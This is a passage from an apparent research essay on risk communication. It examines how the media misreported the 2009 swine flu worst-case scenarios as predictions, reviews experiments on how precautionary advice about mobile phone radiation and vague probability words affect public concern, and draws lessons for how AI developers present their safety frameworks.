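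The same multiplication shows where the July worst case differed from what happened. Williams (2010), reporting on Hine's review for Public Finance, wrote that 800,000 people fell ill, about 1.3% of the population. If 457 of them died, the death rate among the sick was 0.057%. The worst case was therefore about 23 times too high for the share of people who fell ill and 6 times too high for the death rate among them, which made its death toll 142 times too high. Many mild cases probably went uncounted. Including them would shrink the first error and enlarge the second, but the error in the death toll would stay the same.

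Even the lowest of the six totals, 3,100, was nearly seven times the number of known deaths. Someone who read the table as a forecast of between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths would therefore still have been wrong.

The government also had forecasts from SAGE's modellers, who struggled early on because they didn't know how many people had caught the virus without falling seriously ill. After the first wave they had enough data, and Hine found that their forecasts for the second wave were very accurate. But "these figures were never used publicly" because officials were still concentrating on the planning assumptions, so the public heard only figures that were not predictions. Hine recommended that SAGE publish its forecasts regularly in future emergencies, partly because frequent figures would make each one less newsworthy.

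### "A possibility, not a prediction"

In its *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that the government write several planning scenarios, and pointed to Britain's published worst case as a model. PCAST described one "plausible scenario" for the autumn, in which 60 to 120 million Americans would have symptoms, up to 1.8 million would go to hospital, and 30,000 to 90,000 would die. It noted that this was about a third as severe per head as the British worst case.

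The panel headed its scenario "a possibility, not a prediction" and repeated the warning several times. USA Today's headline that day was "U.S. report predicts 30,000 to 90,000 H1N1 deaths", which Columbia Journalism Review's *Media Hype Swine Flu Report* (2009) singled out as perhaps the worst coverage. In the newspaper's story, *Swine flu could infect up to half of the U.S*, Sternberg (2009) called the scenario "the first official prediction" of the coming epidemic's scope. The trade magazine EHS Today's *President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths* made the same mistake and left the lower figure out of its headline.

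Some reporters kept the panel's distinction. Scientific American's *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter* included the warning that the findings were "not a prediction". The New York Times was more restrained than most, and Columbia Journalism Review praised its reporter Donald McNeil for correcting the record. But in the passage the magazine quoted, McNeil called the scenario a "forecast of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths". By December the figure's source was becoming less clear, and the Los Angeles Times (2009) referred to "earlier estimates" that as many as 90,000 people could die.

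USA Today's error was serious, but the panel had made it easier to make. Parts of the scenario are in the plain future tense, such as the statement that cases "will begin to rise exponentially" in early September. The same chapter also contains a real forecast that, compared with an ordinary flu season, the death toll would be "at least as high, if not substantially higher". The panel put ordinary flu deaths at 30,000 to 40,000 a year, so it did expect at least roughly 30,000 deaths, the lower end of its scenario. A newspaper could have accurately reported that as a prediction.

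That prediction was apparently wrong. *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011) put the American toll at 12,469, with a range of 8,868 to 18,306. Even the top of that range is well below 30,000. The comparison is rough, because researchers estimate ordinary flu deaths by other methods. The panel was closer on the number of cases. The paper's estimate was 60.8 million, just inside the panel's range of 60 to 120 million people with symptoms. The panel mainly overestimated how often the sick would die. It had allowed for this by listing a milder scenario, in which doctors had missed many mild cases in the spring, but it gave no death toll for that scenario, which attracted little attention.

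The American estimate includes a correction for unreported deaths, whereas the British figure of 457 includes only known deaths. Comparing the two is therefore not a reliable way to tell which country fared better.

### What American officials did about the number

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main public health agency, distanced itself from the scenario within two days. *CDC leery of estimates about swine flu's toll* (Neergaard, 2009) quotes the agency's flu specialist, Anne Schuchat, on the 90,000 figure: "We don't think that's the most likely scenario." The agency's director, Thomas Frieden, said the evidence suggested that deaths wouldn't reach that level if the virus didn't change. Discover magazine quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped prepare the panel's report, as saying that if he were betting on the most likely number, it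 would be lower than 90,000.

These corrections were useful, but they also caused some confusion. A CDC spokesman called the scenario a worst case, according to CIDRAP's *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009), although the panel had listed a more severe alternative in case the virus changed. The CDC also had its own worst case from July, which was slightly more severe than the panel's. The Spokesman-Review's *CDC warns of ‘worst case’ flu* reported that the agency did not expect it to occur. Officials had told the public that 90,000 deaths was probably too high, but when reporters asked what the CDC did expect, it declined to give a number.

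Some officials also found the alarm useful. Glen Nowak, who ran the CDC's media relations, told reporters that "anything that helps break complacency is a useful tool". DeNoon's *90,000 Swine Flu Deaths?* reports that Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, called the panel's report "quite helpful" in justifying the government's preparations. The panel's repeated warnings suggest that it didn't publish its scenario to frighten people, and Nowak's remark doesn't show that it did. But if the CDC welcomed the alarm, it had less reason to correct the misreading that caused it.

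### Was the money wasted?

When the pandemic turned out to be mild, critics accused the British government of wasting money and, as StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* recalled, of "overreacting and raising public fears". The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* judged that the warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic". That would be a fair criticism of a forecast, but the figure was a worst case.

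Williams reported that about £655 million of the £1.2 billion was spent in anticipation of a flu pandemic, and Digital Health's *Hine calls for evaluation of flu line* (2010) reported that £1 billion of the total went on drugs. On 26 June 2009 the government signed contracts for 132 million doses of vaccine, enough to give everyone in the country two. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and far fewer people needed the vaccine than ministers had feared. One supplier, GlaxoSmithKline, had refused a clause that would have let the government cancel its order, but after negotiations Britain took just under 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from the company.

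Hine defended the spending, calling the response "proportionate and effective". She agreed with those who told her that the question was how much to pay for insurance against a very severe virus. On that view, the low death toll alone does not show that the plan was wrong.

A rough calculation supports her. The government signed the contracts three weeks before it published the 65,000 figure, so that figure can't have been the reason for them. In May, SAGE had thought the death rate was probably near the bottom of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. If 30% of people fell ill and 1.4% of them died, about 260,000 people would die. If the government valued each prevented death at £1 million, and the whole £1.2 billion response prevented half of those deaths, the response would be worth £130 billion in such a pandemic. It would then be worth buying if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.9%.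 If the vaccine came so late that the response prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the chance would have to be above about 4.6%. Delay was a real concern, because vaccination didn't begin until 21 October, during the second wave.

The critics have a better case about how ministers made the decision. Hine found that on 11 May they chose to buy vaccine for everyone, before officials had set out all the options. The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from 2007 and concerned a different virus, H5N1 bird flu. She recommended more flexible contracts and wanted ministers to choose deliberately, early in a pandemic, between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while watching for signs of something worse. She noted that people tend to assume the worst in an emergency without making that choice.

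### Preparing for one disaster and getting another

Reporters had mistaken a planning scenario for a prediction. Planners can make a related mistake by preparing for one scenario as if no other disaster could happen.

The American panel described an early example. In January 1976 a new swine flu virus infected army recruits in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and about 45 million people were vaccinated. The virus never spread beyond the base, but about one in 100,000 of those vaccinated, or roughly 450 people, developed a paralysing disorder. The panel called the response "premised only on the 'worst case' scenario". It thought the main error was deciding to make the vaccine, give it to everyone and announce the campaign all at once, with no point at which officials would reconsider.

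Before COVID-19, Britain prepared for the wrong disease. *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined how well the country had prepared. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, summarised five flaws the inquiry found in the planning. The first was that planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. Another was that they concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread.

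These two flaws are connected. The 750,000 worst case left out any government response. That makes sense for estimating deaths in an unchecked pandemic, but it gives planners little help in choosing measures to prevent them. The 2007 national plan also assumed that Britain couldn't stop a flu pandemic from spreading, and relied heavily on antiviral drugs and vaccines. In 2009 the government raised its antiviral stockpile to cover 80% of the population. Those drugs work against influenza viruses and couldn't replace a plan to slow a coronavirus.

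A plan for the worst case generally covers milder ones when the scenarios differ only in size. A region with mortuary space for 65,000 deaths can manage 457. But the plan won't necessarily cover a different kind of scenario, because a country can have plenty of flu drugs and too little capacity to test people for a new virus.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" towards a wider range of scenarios that better represents the different risks. PCAST had given similar advice in 2009, as had Hine in 2010, when she asked for vaccination strategies for both severe and milder viruses. Hine also asked health departments to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case", but the government still used it in its risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019.

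More scenarios would help planners but wouldn't necessarily improve the headlines. Donaldson's figures included six possible death tolls, and people remembered the largest.

### Why the figures were easy to misread

A large death toll is easier to remember and to fit in a headline than the assumptions behind it. Officials could have made the 65,000 figure less prominent by opening with the outcome they thought most likely. They may not have known what that was in July, but they did by the autumn.

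Leaving out the probability did more damage. "Reasonable" and "plausible" mean that an event could happen but don't indicate how often such events do, and experiments have found that people interpret such words very differently. Hine thought that "reasonable worst case" suggested a relatively likely outcome, when such outcomes were usually relatively unlikely. Officials had too little data in July for a precise figure, but they could still have given a rough one, such as "we think the chance is well below one in ten", if that was their view. Schuchat's statement that 90,000 deaths was not the most likely outcome also lacked a number but was more informative than "plausible".

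The figures also carried weight because they came from the chief medical officer. Walsh called 65,000 deaths "extreme and unlikely" but not impossible, and asked his readers whether the source "makes it okay for headlines". Many editors evidently thought it did. The chief medical officer's caveat could do little to change this, because the government had published no forecast for them to print instead. If the modellers' forecasts had appeared beside the planning figures that autumn, newspapers could still have chosen the larger number, but they would have found it much harder to call that number the government's prediction.

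## Experiments on precautionary advice about mobile phones

The swine flu plans contained alarming numbers, which newspapers repeated. Announcing a precaution, even without numbers, could also make people think a danger is more likely or more serious. The longest series of experiments on this question concerns mobile phones.

Mobile phones communicate with masts, called base stations, by radio waves, which slightly warm the body. The commission that recommends safety limits for these waves found no harm below a certain level of whole-body exposure, and set the public limit at a fiftieth of that level. Most health authorities find no convincing evidence of danger within the limits. But in 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic", because limited evidence linked heavy phone use to brain tumours.

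Health authorities in 20 of 35 countries recommended precautions for mobile phone use, according to *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Germany's radiation agency, for example, suggested keeping calls short and using a headset. Some officials also hoped that precautions would calm the public.

### The first experiments

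Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions calm people. They thought people might either trust the authorities more and worry less, or take the precaution as a sign that the danger was real.

In October 2003 the researchers gave 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for these radio waves. It mentioned a debate about the risks and the commission's view that current limits were adequate. Some participants read only this, while the rest also read about one of three precautions: the commission wanted exposure from phones kept as low as possible, many local communities demanded that base stations be kept away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to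 7.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant for the Swiss limits and the siting demands, and just short of significant for the commission's advice. The choice of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Before reading, the groups had given similar ratings to six other dangers, such as smoking and nuclear power, so they probably started out about equally worried.

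Half of the texts also said that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. Adding this sentence did not change the ratings, although such uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. Readers seem to have reacted to the precautions rather than the uncertainty, but Wiedemann and Schütz thought the sentence might have been too weak to have an effect.

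*The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006), a Swiss replication, again found that precautions could raise concern. Its 639 participants came from two universities in the German- and French-speaking parts of the country.

### Larger samples and weaker effects

The effect was less consistent across a wider range of countries. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) pooled experiments on 3,902 students of the social sciences and humanities from nine countries, including India, Brazil and the United States. The researchers varied the precaution, how the text framed it, and whether people rated phones or base stations first. Results differed by country and gave "only partial support" to the idea that precautions raise concern, and none to the opposite idea, that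 precautions reassure people.

Students may not react to precautionary advice in the same way as the general population. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) studied 1,717 Australians chosen to resemble the general population in age, gender and region. One group read nothing, another read that current limits were safe, and a third also read advice such as using a headset or a landline. The three groups did not differ significantly in how dangerous they thought phones were. Besides the different sample, one possible reason is that the researchers asked about the danger "while you talk on the phone", whereas earlier studies asked about phones in general.

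The researchers had expected the advice to cause alarm, so they also tested two ways of improving it. Adding a paragraph explaining that the advice was meant for people who were already concerned had no effect. The other addition explained that the precautions work because exposure falls steeply with distance and a person's own phone usually exposes them to more radiation than base stations do. People who read this had more faith in the precautions, but they also rated phones as 0.33 standard deviations more dangerous for someone who took no precautions (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). Their rating of the danger with precautions did not change. The explanation may have backfired by teaching people that the main source of exposure was the phone at their ear. It was also the longest text, so the amount of information may have contributed.

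Böhmert's thesis combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. The analysis covered only studies that told people harm was unproven and compared groups whose texts differed only in the precaution.

| What people rated | Average increase, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from mobile phones | 0.14 | 0.003 to 0.27 |
| Danger from base stations | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
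| Danger from such radiation in general | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.14 means that about 54% of the time, a random person who read about a precaution would rate phones as more dangerous than a random person who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The estimate for phones comes from nine comparisons in three studies. Including the Australian study that found no effect would probably have made it smaller.

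Two recent studies by one research team concerned 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) included 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) included 2,169 people in the same two countries. In both studies, all participants read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainty remained, and some also read tips for reducing their own exposure.

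The tips did not significantly raise people's worry in either study, but they did raise ratings of how dangerous phones are if people take no precautions. In the first study, the average German rating rose from 3.21 to 3.56 on a 7-point scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. The increase in Greece, from 4.40 to 4.64, could have been due to chance. In the second study, the average across both countries rose from 3.90 to 4.26.

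A third group in the second study also read an explanation that prevention deals with known dangers and precaution with unproven ones. The researchers had predicted that this would lower concern, but people who read the explanation averaged 3.61 on a 7-point scale of worry, compared with 3.31 for those who read only the basic text. Countries differed much more than this, with Greeks averaging 4.30 and Germans 2.55.

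### Who reacts, and whether they become distressed

People can react very differently to precautionary advice, and an average doesn't show this. Böhmert describes a study by Nielsen and colleagues in which about 35% of participants reported more concern after reading about precautions, roughly half reported no change, and the rest reported less concern.

In *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017) studied 298 Australian university students to find out who reacts to precautionary messages. Some students read that certain experts strongly recommended, as a precaution, that young children not use mobile phones at all. These students felt more threatened by phones, with a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. A similar text about keeping base stations away from schools had no clear effect on how threatening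 base stations seemed.

The reaction to the phone text was strongest among women who were not generally anxious, with an estimated increase of 0.57 points on a five-point scale. This result calls for caution because only 76 participants were men and the researchers ran 18 analyses without correcting for the number of tests. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues later described the findings on gender and anxiety as inconsistent across studies.

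Reading about precautions did not distress the students. On a questionnaire about how anxious they felt at that moment, they scored 36.7 and the other students scored 38.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scores were close to the Australian average for their age. People can evidently judge something to be more dangerous without feeling more anxious.

In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues tested whether precautionary advice causes nocebo responses, which are physical symptoms that people develop because they expect to be harmed. They sat 137 people in front of a fake wireless router and told them it was on. Those who had read precautionary advice did not report more symptoms than the others.

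### Effects on trust

Officials might accept a little extra concern if precautions made people trust them more. The early experiments found no such increase in trust, and two of them found a decrease.

| Study | Precaution | Trust in what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005, second experiment, 84 people | Residents help to decide where base stations go | Protection of public health | Lower, by roughly half a standard deviation |
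| Wiedemann and colleagues, 2006 | Precautionary measures against radiation | Protection of public health | No clear effect |
| Boehmert and colleagues, 2017 | No phones for young children; no base stations near schools | Protection of public health | Lower for phones, by 0.29 standard deviations; no clear change for base stations |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2025 | Tips for using one's own phone | National radiation authorities | No loss in either country |
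| Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues, 2026 | Tips for using one's own phone | National radiation authorities | Almost identical, 4.44 without the tips and 4.42 with them |

The newer studies asked about a different kind of trust, so the results are not strictly comparable. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that the type of precaution also matters. Readers can buy a headset, but they can't change a national exposure limit or move a base station. In the 2025 study by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, people who read the tips felt more able to control their own exposure, which may have offset any suspicion that the authorities were worried.

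### When it makes sense to infer danger from a precaution

Wiedemann and Schütz explain their results by saying that people see a precaution as a "cue that a risk might be real." Boehmert and colleagues quote a British focus group participant who said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on."

This inference can be perfectly rational. It depends on how much more likely the agency is to recommend caution if the danger is real than if it is not. By Bayes' rule,

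odds of danger after the advice = odds before × P(advice if dangerous) / P(advice if harmless).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that phones are harmful, and that the agency would recommend caution about a harmful product 90% of the time. If the agency would recommend caution about a harmless product only 10% of the time, its advice should raise that person's estimate to 32%. If it would do so 60% of the time, because it recommends caution whenever a question is unsettled, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. If it recommends caution equally often for harmful and harmless products, the estimate should stay at 5%.

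Readers can learn about phones from the agency's advice only if the agency also knows something they don't. Someone who had read the same research and knew the agency's policy would learn nothing new about phones from it. Advice that takes little effort is weak evidence, for the same reason that small spending on safeguards is.

Participants may not have reasoned this carefully. In the first Innsbruck experiment, a recommendation from an expert commission should have been better evidence of danger than a demand from local communities, which may only show that other people are worried. Yet the average ratings were similar for all three precautions. With about 60 people reading each text, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

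The later results count against a rival explanation, which is that the advice seems inconsistent and people resolve the contradiction by deciding that the limits aren't safe. Another focus group member did find it "quite contradictory" to say there was no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. But the paragraph meant to make the advice more consistent had no effect on concern in Australia, although the researchers didn't check whether readers found it more consistent. In both 5G studies, people rated the text with precautions as *more* consistent than the text without them.

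The more promising explanation is therefore that people inferred danger from the agency's action, but these experiments didn't test this directly. The researchers could have asked people what they thought the agency knew, or told some of them that it gives the same advice about every unproven risk. The main questions were also about how "threatened" people felt or how "dangerous" phones were, so a higher rating could mean that a reader thought harm was more likely, or that it would be more serious if it happened. The 2025 study included separate questions about likelihood and seriousness, but its analysis left them out.

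### How much the extra concern matters

Any mention of radiation may worry people, even without precautionary advice. Boehmert and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to become more concerned after reading information brochures, even ones that contained no precautions. If any mention has this effect, an agency could not avoid worrying people by leaving out the advice. But the evidence is mixed, because participants in the 2016 Australian experiment who read nothing were not significantly less concerned than those who read the basic text.

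The concern may also be short-lived. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of participants expressed high concern about such radiation but did not often think about it in daily life, while only 13% were highly concerned and thought about it often. A rating given minutes after reading a text may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will feel the following week.

The extra concern may be appropriate. An agency that wants people to use headsets has little reason to object if they conclude that calls without one are more dangerous than they had thought. In the 5G studies, the main change was that people saw such calls as more dangerous. Some concern may also be necessary for the advice to work. In a Swiss study by Cousin and Siegrist that Böhmert describes, 54% of those who read a booklet with precautions were inclined to change how they used their phones, compared with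 35% of those who read the booklet without the precautions.

Health agencies want people to be more concerned about smoking because its harm is proven. The case for raising concern about phones has become weaker, since years of research have made serious harm look less likely. The experiments can't show whether readers overreacted, because nobody knows what level of concern would be correct on a scale from 1 to 7. None of these studies found that announcing a precaution lowered concern on average, so officials shouldn't announce one merely to calm people down.

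### From phones to AI plans

None of these experiments involved AI, and the size of the effect would probably be different for AI. Nearly everyone in these studies had probably used a mobile phone for years, and a few paragraphs are unlikely to change opinions based on that much experience. Many people have used a chatbot, but far fewer have a settled view on whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, so an announcement about such a model could influence them more.

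The precautions also differ. Safety frameworks mostly place duties on the developer, and a member of the public can't install classifiers or protect a model's weights. This makes the frameworks more like the exposure limits and siting rules in the early experiments than the tips in the 5G studies. If a sense of control prevented a loss of trust in Germany and Greece, AI developers can't count on the same result. An AI developer is also describing the dangers of its own product, whereas a radiation agency doesn't sell phones. Some readers might trust a company more for admitting a danger, and others might suspect it of advertising.

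The finding that the explanatory paragraphs failed is more likely to apply to AI. Anthropic was right to stress that its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a precaution, but the 2026 study gives little reason to expect that explaining the idea of precaution will keep people from becoming more concerned.

The two cases also differ in who has the evidence about the danger. Radiation agencies rely mainly on published research, so their advice reveals little that an informed outsider couldn't find out. AI developers test their own models and often know the results before anyone else. If a developer activates safeguards because of results that outsiders haven't seen, outsiders have good reason to raise their estimate of the danger, by an amount that depends on how readily the company takes precautions. They have much less reason to do so if the developer only publishes a threshold for future models,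 since the EU's code calls for such a threshold from its signatories anyway.

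## Experiments on how people read "could", "possible" and "unlikely"

The mobile phone experiments tested whether announcing a precaution changes how people see a danger. The wording of a plan may also affect this. Safety frameworks describe most dangers with words such as "could" and "plausible", and decades of psychology research have found that people attach very different probabilities to such words.

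### What can happen and what will happen

In four experiments, Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people ranges of outcomes, such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences containing "can" or "will". People tended to use "will" for low or middle values and "can" for the maximum, so they tended to write that the batteries "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5 hours. They did the same for good and bad events.

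In a fifth experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe fairly probable outcomes. Teigen and Filkuková called this a possible "communication paradox", because most speakers use "can" for outcomes so extreme that they are unlikely. If only 5% of the batteries last 3.5 hours, a seller who says they can last that long is telling the truth, but many customers will expect a much larger share to do so.

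The problem may be worse for warnings. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen asked people how common the effects of products such as cosmetics and drugs were. Participants judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than benefits that "can" happen.

"Unlikely" causes a similar mismatch. It typically conveys a probability of 10% to 40%, but Juanchich and colleagues describe experiments in which people used it for values higher than any in the sample. A reader may therefore infer a 25% chance when the writer means "almost never".

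OpenAI describes a new biological agent that could kill millions. Like the 3.5-hour battery life, this is an extreme outcome, and some readers will have thought it fairly likely.

### Two meanings of "possible"

*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a paper on how AI models express uncertainty, pools human studies for comparison. On average, people took "could be" to mean a 47% chance, "possible" 46% and "barely possible" 13%.

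These averages hide a lot of disagreement. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people's readings of "possible" range from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that "possible" has the widest spread of any common probability word, with people split between readings near zero and readings near 50%. Both readings are reasonable, because "possible" can mean only that an event isn't impossible (near zero) or that it could go either way (near 50%).

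Teigen (2025) explains that such phrases also direct attention, with "a chance" and "a possibility" emphasising that something may happen, and "a doubt" and "uncertain" that it may not. A developer could describe the same test results as "a possibility that the model has crossed the threshold" or as "uncertainty about whether it has", and the first would probably sound more alarming. OpenAI used both kinds of phrase for GPT-5.3-Codex, and quoting only "definitive evidence" or only "cannot rule out" would have been misleading.

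### Does a worse outcome sound more likely?

In one experiment by Weber and Hilton, people imagined a doctor telling them that they had, for example, a "slight chance" of developing a condition, then estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. According to Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), the phrases were the same for each condition, but the conditions ranged from warts to skin cancer. Weber and Hilton concluded in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) that people's estimates depended on both how severe and how common they thought the condition was. These two factors did not explain all the differences in the estimates.

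Severity and frequency are hard to separate because the worst events are often rare. Later studies, including Harris and Corner (2011), controlled for how common the events were. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that in these studies the same phrase suggested a higher probability when the consequences were worse. One explanation is that people expect speakers to be tactful about serious outcomes. A patient who hears that cancer is "possible" may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, but has less reason to suspect this when the diagnosis is warts.

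How common an event seems has its own strong effect on how people read words like "possible". Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked professional weather forecasters to interpret such words in medical situations and students to interpret them in everyday forecasts. The more common an event seemed, the higher the probability people read into the words.

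For an AI catastrophe, these effects probably work in opposite directions, since the outcome would be terrible but has never happened. Without a record of how common it is, readers have to rely on their own opinions. Someone who thinks AI-assisted plagues are fanciful may read "could" as a chance close to zero, while someone who already expects one may read the same sentence as confirmation. If so, a warning that relies on "could" will do little to bring their views closer together.

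### The climate panel's dictionary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to avoid this problem by defining its probability words. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as the panel intends.

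The researchers showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence.

Readers who saw no numbers in the sentences interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely", which means above 90%, to be below 70%. Their median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Double negatives in some sentences, such as one about heat waves being very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, may have made the low-probability terms harder to understand.

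Letting readers open the table helped only a little. For "very unlikely", about half of the readers gave a range entirely above 10%, whether they had the table (52%) or not (51%). Putting numbers in the sentences worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

A larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. It compared sentences accompanied by the panel's table with sentences that also contained the numbers. The results in the last two columns here come from Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*.

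| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers, 2009 | Median reading with numbers, 2009 | Readings that fit the definition without numbers, 2014 | Readings that fit with numbers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

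Including the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the rate of correct readings for the two extreme terms, but surprisingly, most readers still got those terms wrong. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people may have been unable to set aside their own views on the climate.

An American survey experiment supports this explanation. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that people's readings varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, whereas the 2009 study had found no consistent pattern of this kind. In the 2012 experiment, adding numbers helped people whatever their politics.

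Budescu also recommended changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. When he and other colleagues derived new definitions from how Americans used the words, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched them, compared with 26% for the panel's definitions. An AI developer that has never defined "unlikely" could adopt definitions that match ordinary usage from the start.

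Windschitl and Weber found that context affected how certain an event felt to people even when they had an expert's numerical forecast, such as "70%". Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people learned the probability of catching malaria on a trip. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta later remembered a higher number than those who thought it was to Honolulu.

### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely

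Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because more things then have to happen as described, but people often rate the more detailed scenario as more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The average estimates, published in 1983, were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

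The invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made this kind of mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, much less often when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted a description than when they gave percentages.

Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that each group considered the result it had imagined more likely. But Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were *less* likely to catch it. *The narrative bias revisited*, a paper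 on how stories affect perceived risk, cites evidence that highly emotional accounts of vaccine side effects raise perceived risk more than less emotional ones.

Safety frameworks can make a danger seem more likely than it is, because developers such as OpenAI cover a danger only if they can trace a causal path to it. Suppose a company describes four steps to a biological attack, each with a 50% chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is about 6%, but a reader who finds every step believable may conclude that the attack is likely. Leaving out the steps would be worse, because outsiders could no longer check the reasoning, but the company could give the probability of the whole sequence beside them.

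### Disclaimers and strong denials

In 2009, President Obama's science advisers labelled their swine flu scenario "a possibility, not a prediction", but newspapers called it a prediction. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a disclaimer changes what ordinary readers believe. *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013) comes closest, but its disclaimers were about the bias that patients' stories can cause.

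The climate studies provide some indirect evidence on disclaimers. The panel's table was a kind of disclaimer, since it explained how to interpret the words, but it had little effect when readers had to look it up. A disclaimer in the same sentence as the scenario might work better, though readers would still learn only what the scenario isn't and would have to guess its probability.

A company that denies a danger outright may make readers think the risk is greater. Betsch and Sachse tested strong denials in two experiments, described in the BPS Research Digest (2012). They asked 115 people to imagine that a doctor had recommended vaccinating their baby against an invented disease. Everyone read claims that vaccines were dangerous, followed by a reply. Those who read that there was "no evidence" for the claims thought the vaccine was riskier than those who read that there was "only sporadic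 evidence".

In the second experiment, with 119 people, the strong denial backfired only when it came from a drug company, not when it came from a government health department. Strong denials from AI developers might backfire too, since they also describe the safety of their own products. But the samples were small, and other backfire effects have not always replicated. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a replication of a different study, found that none of its corrections increased people's misconceptions.

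Weaker wording can also raise concern. In a 2026 experiment described by the University of Erfurt, some people read an official vaccine message that had been changed to express more uncertainty. They thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to be vaccinated. Betsch, who also worked on this study, concluded that the uncertainty in a message should match the evidence. An AI company following this advice would plainly rule out a danger when its tests support doing so, and otherwise describe how much doubt remains.

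### How the public reacts to warnings about AI

As of early December 2026, no randomised experiment seems to have tested how the public reads an AI company's warnings or safety framework. Several studies cover related questions.

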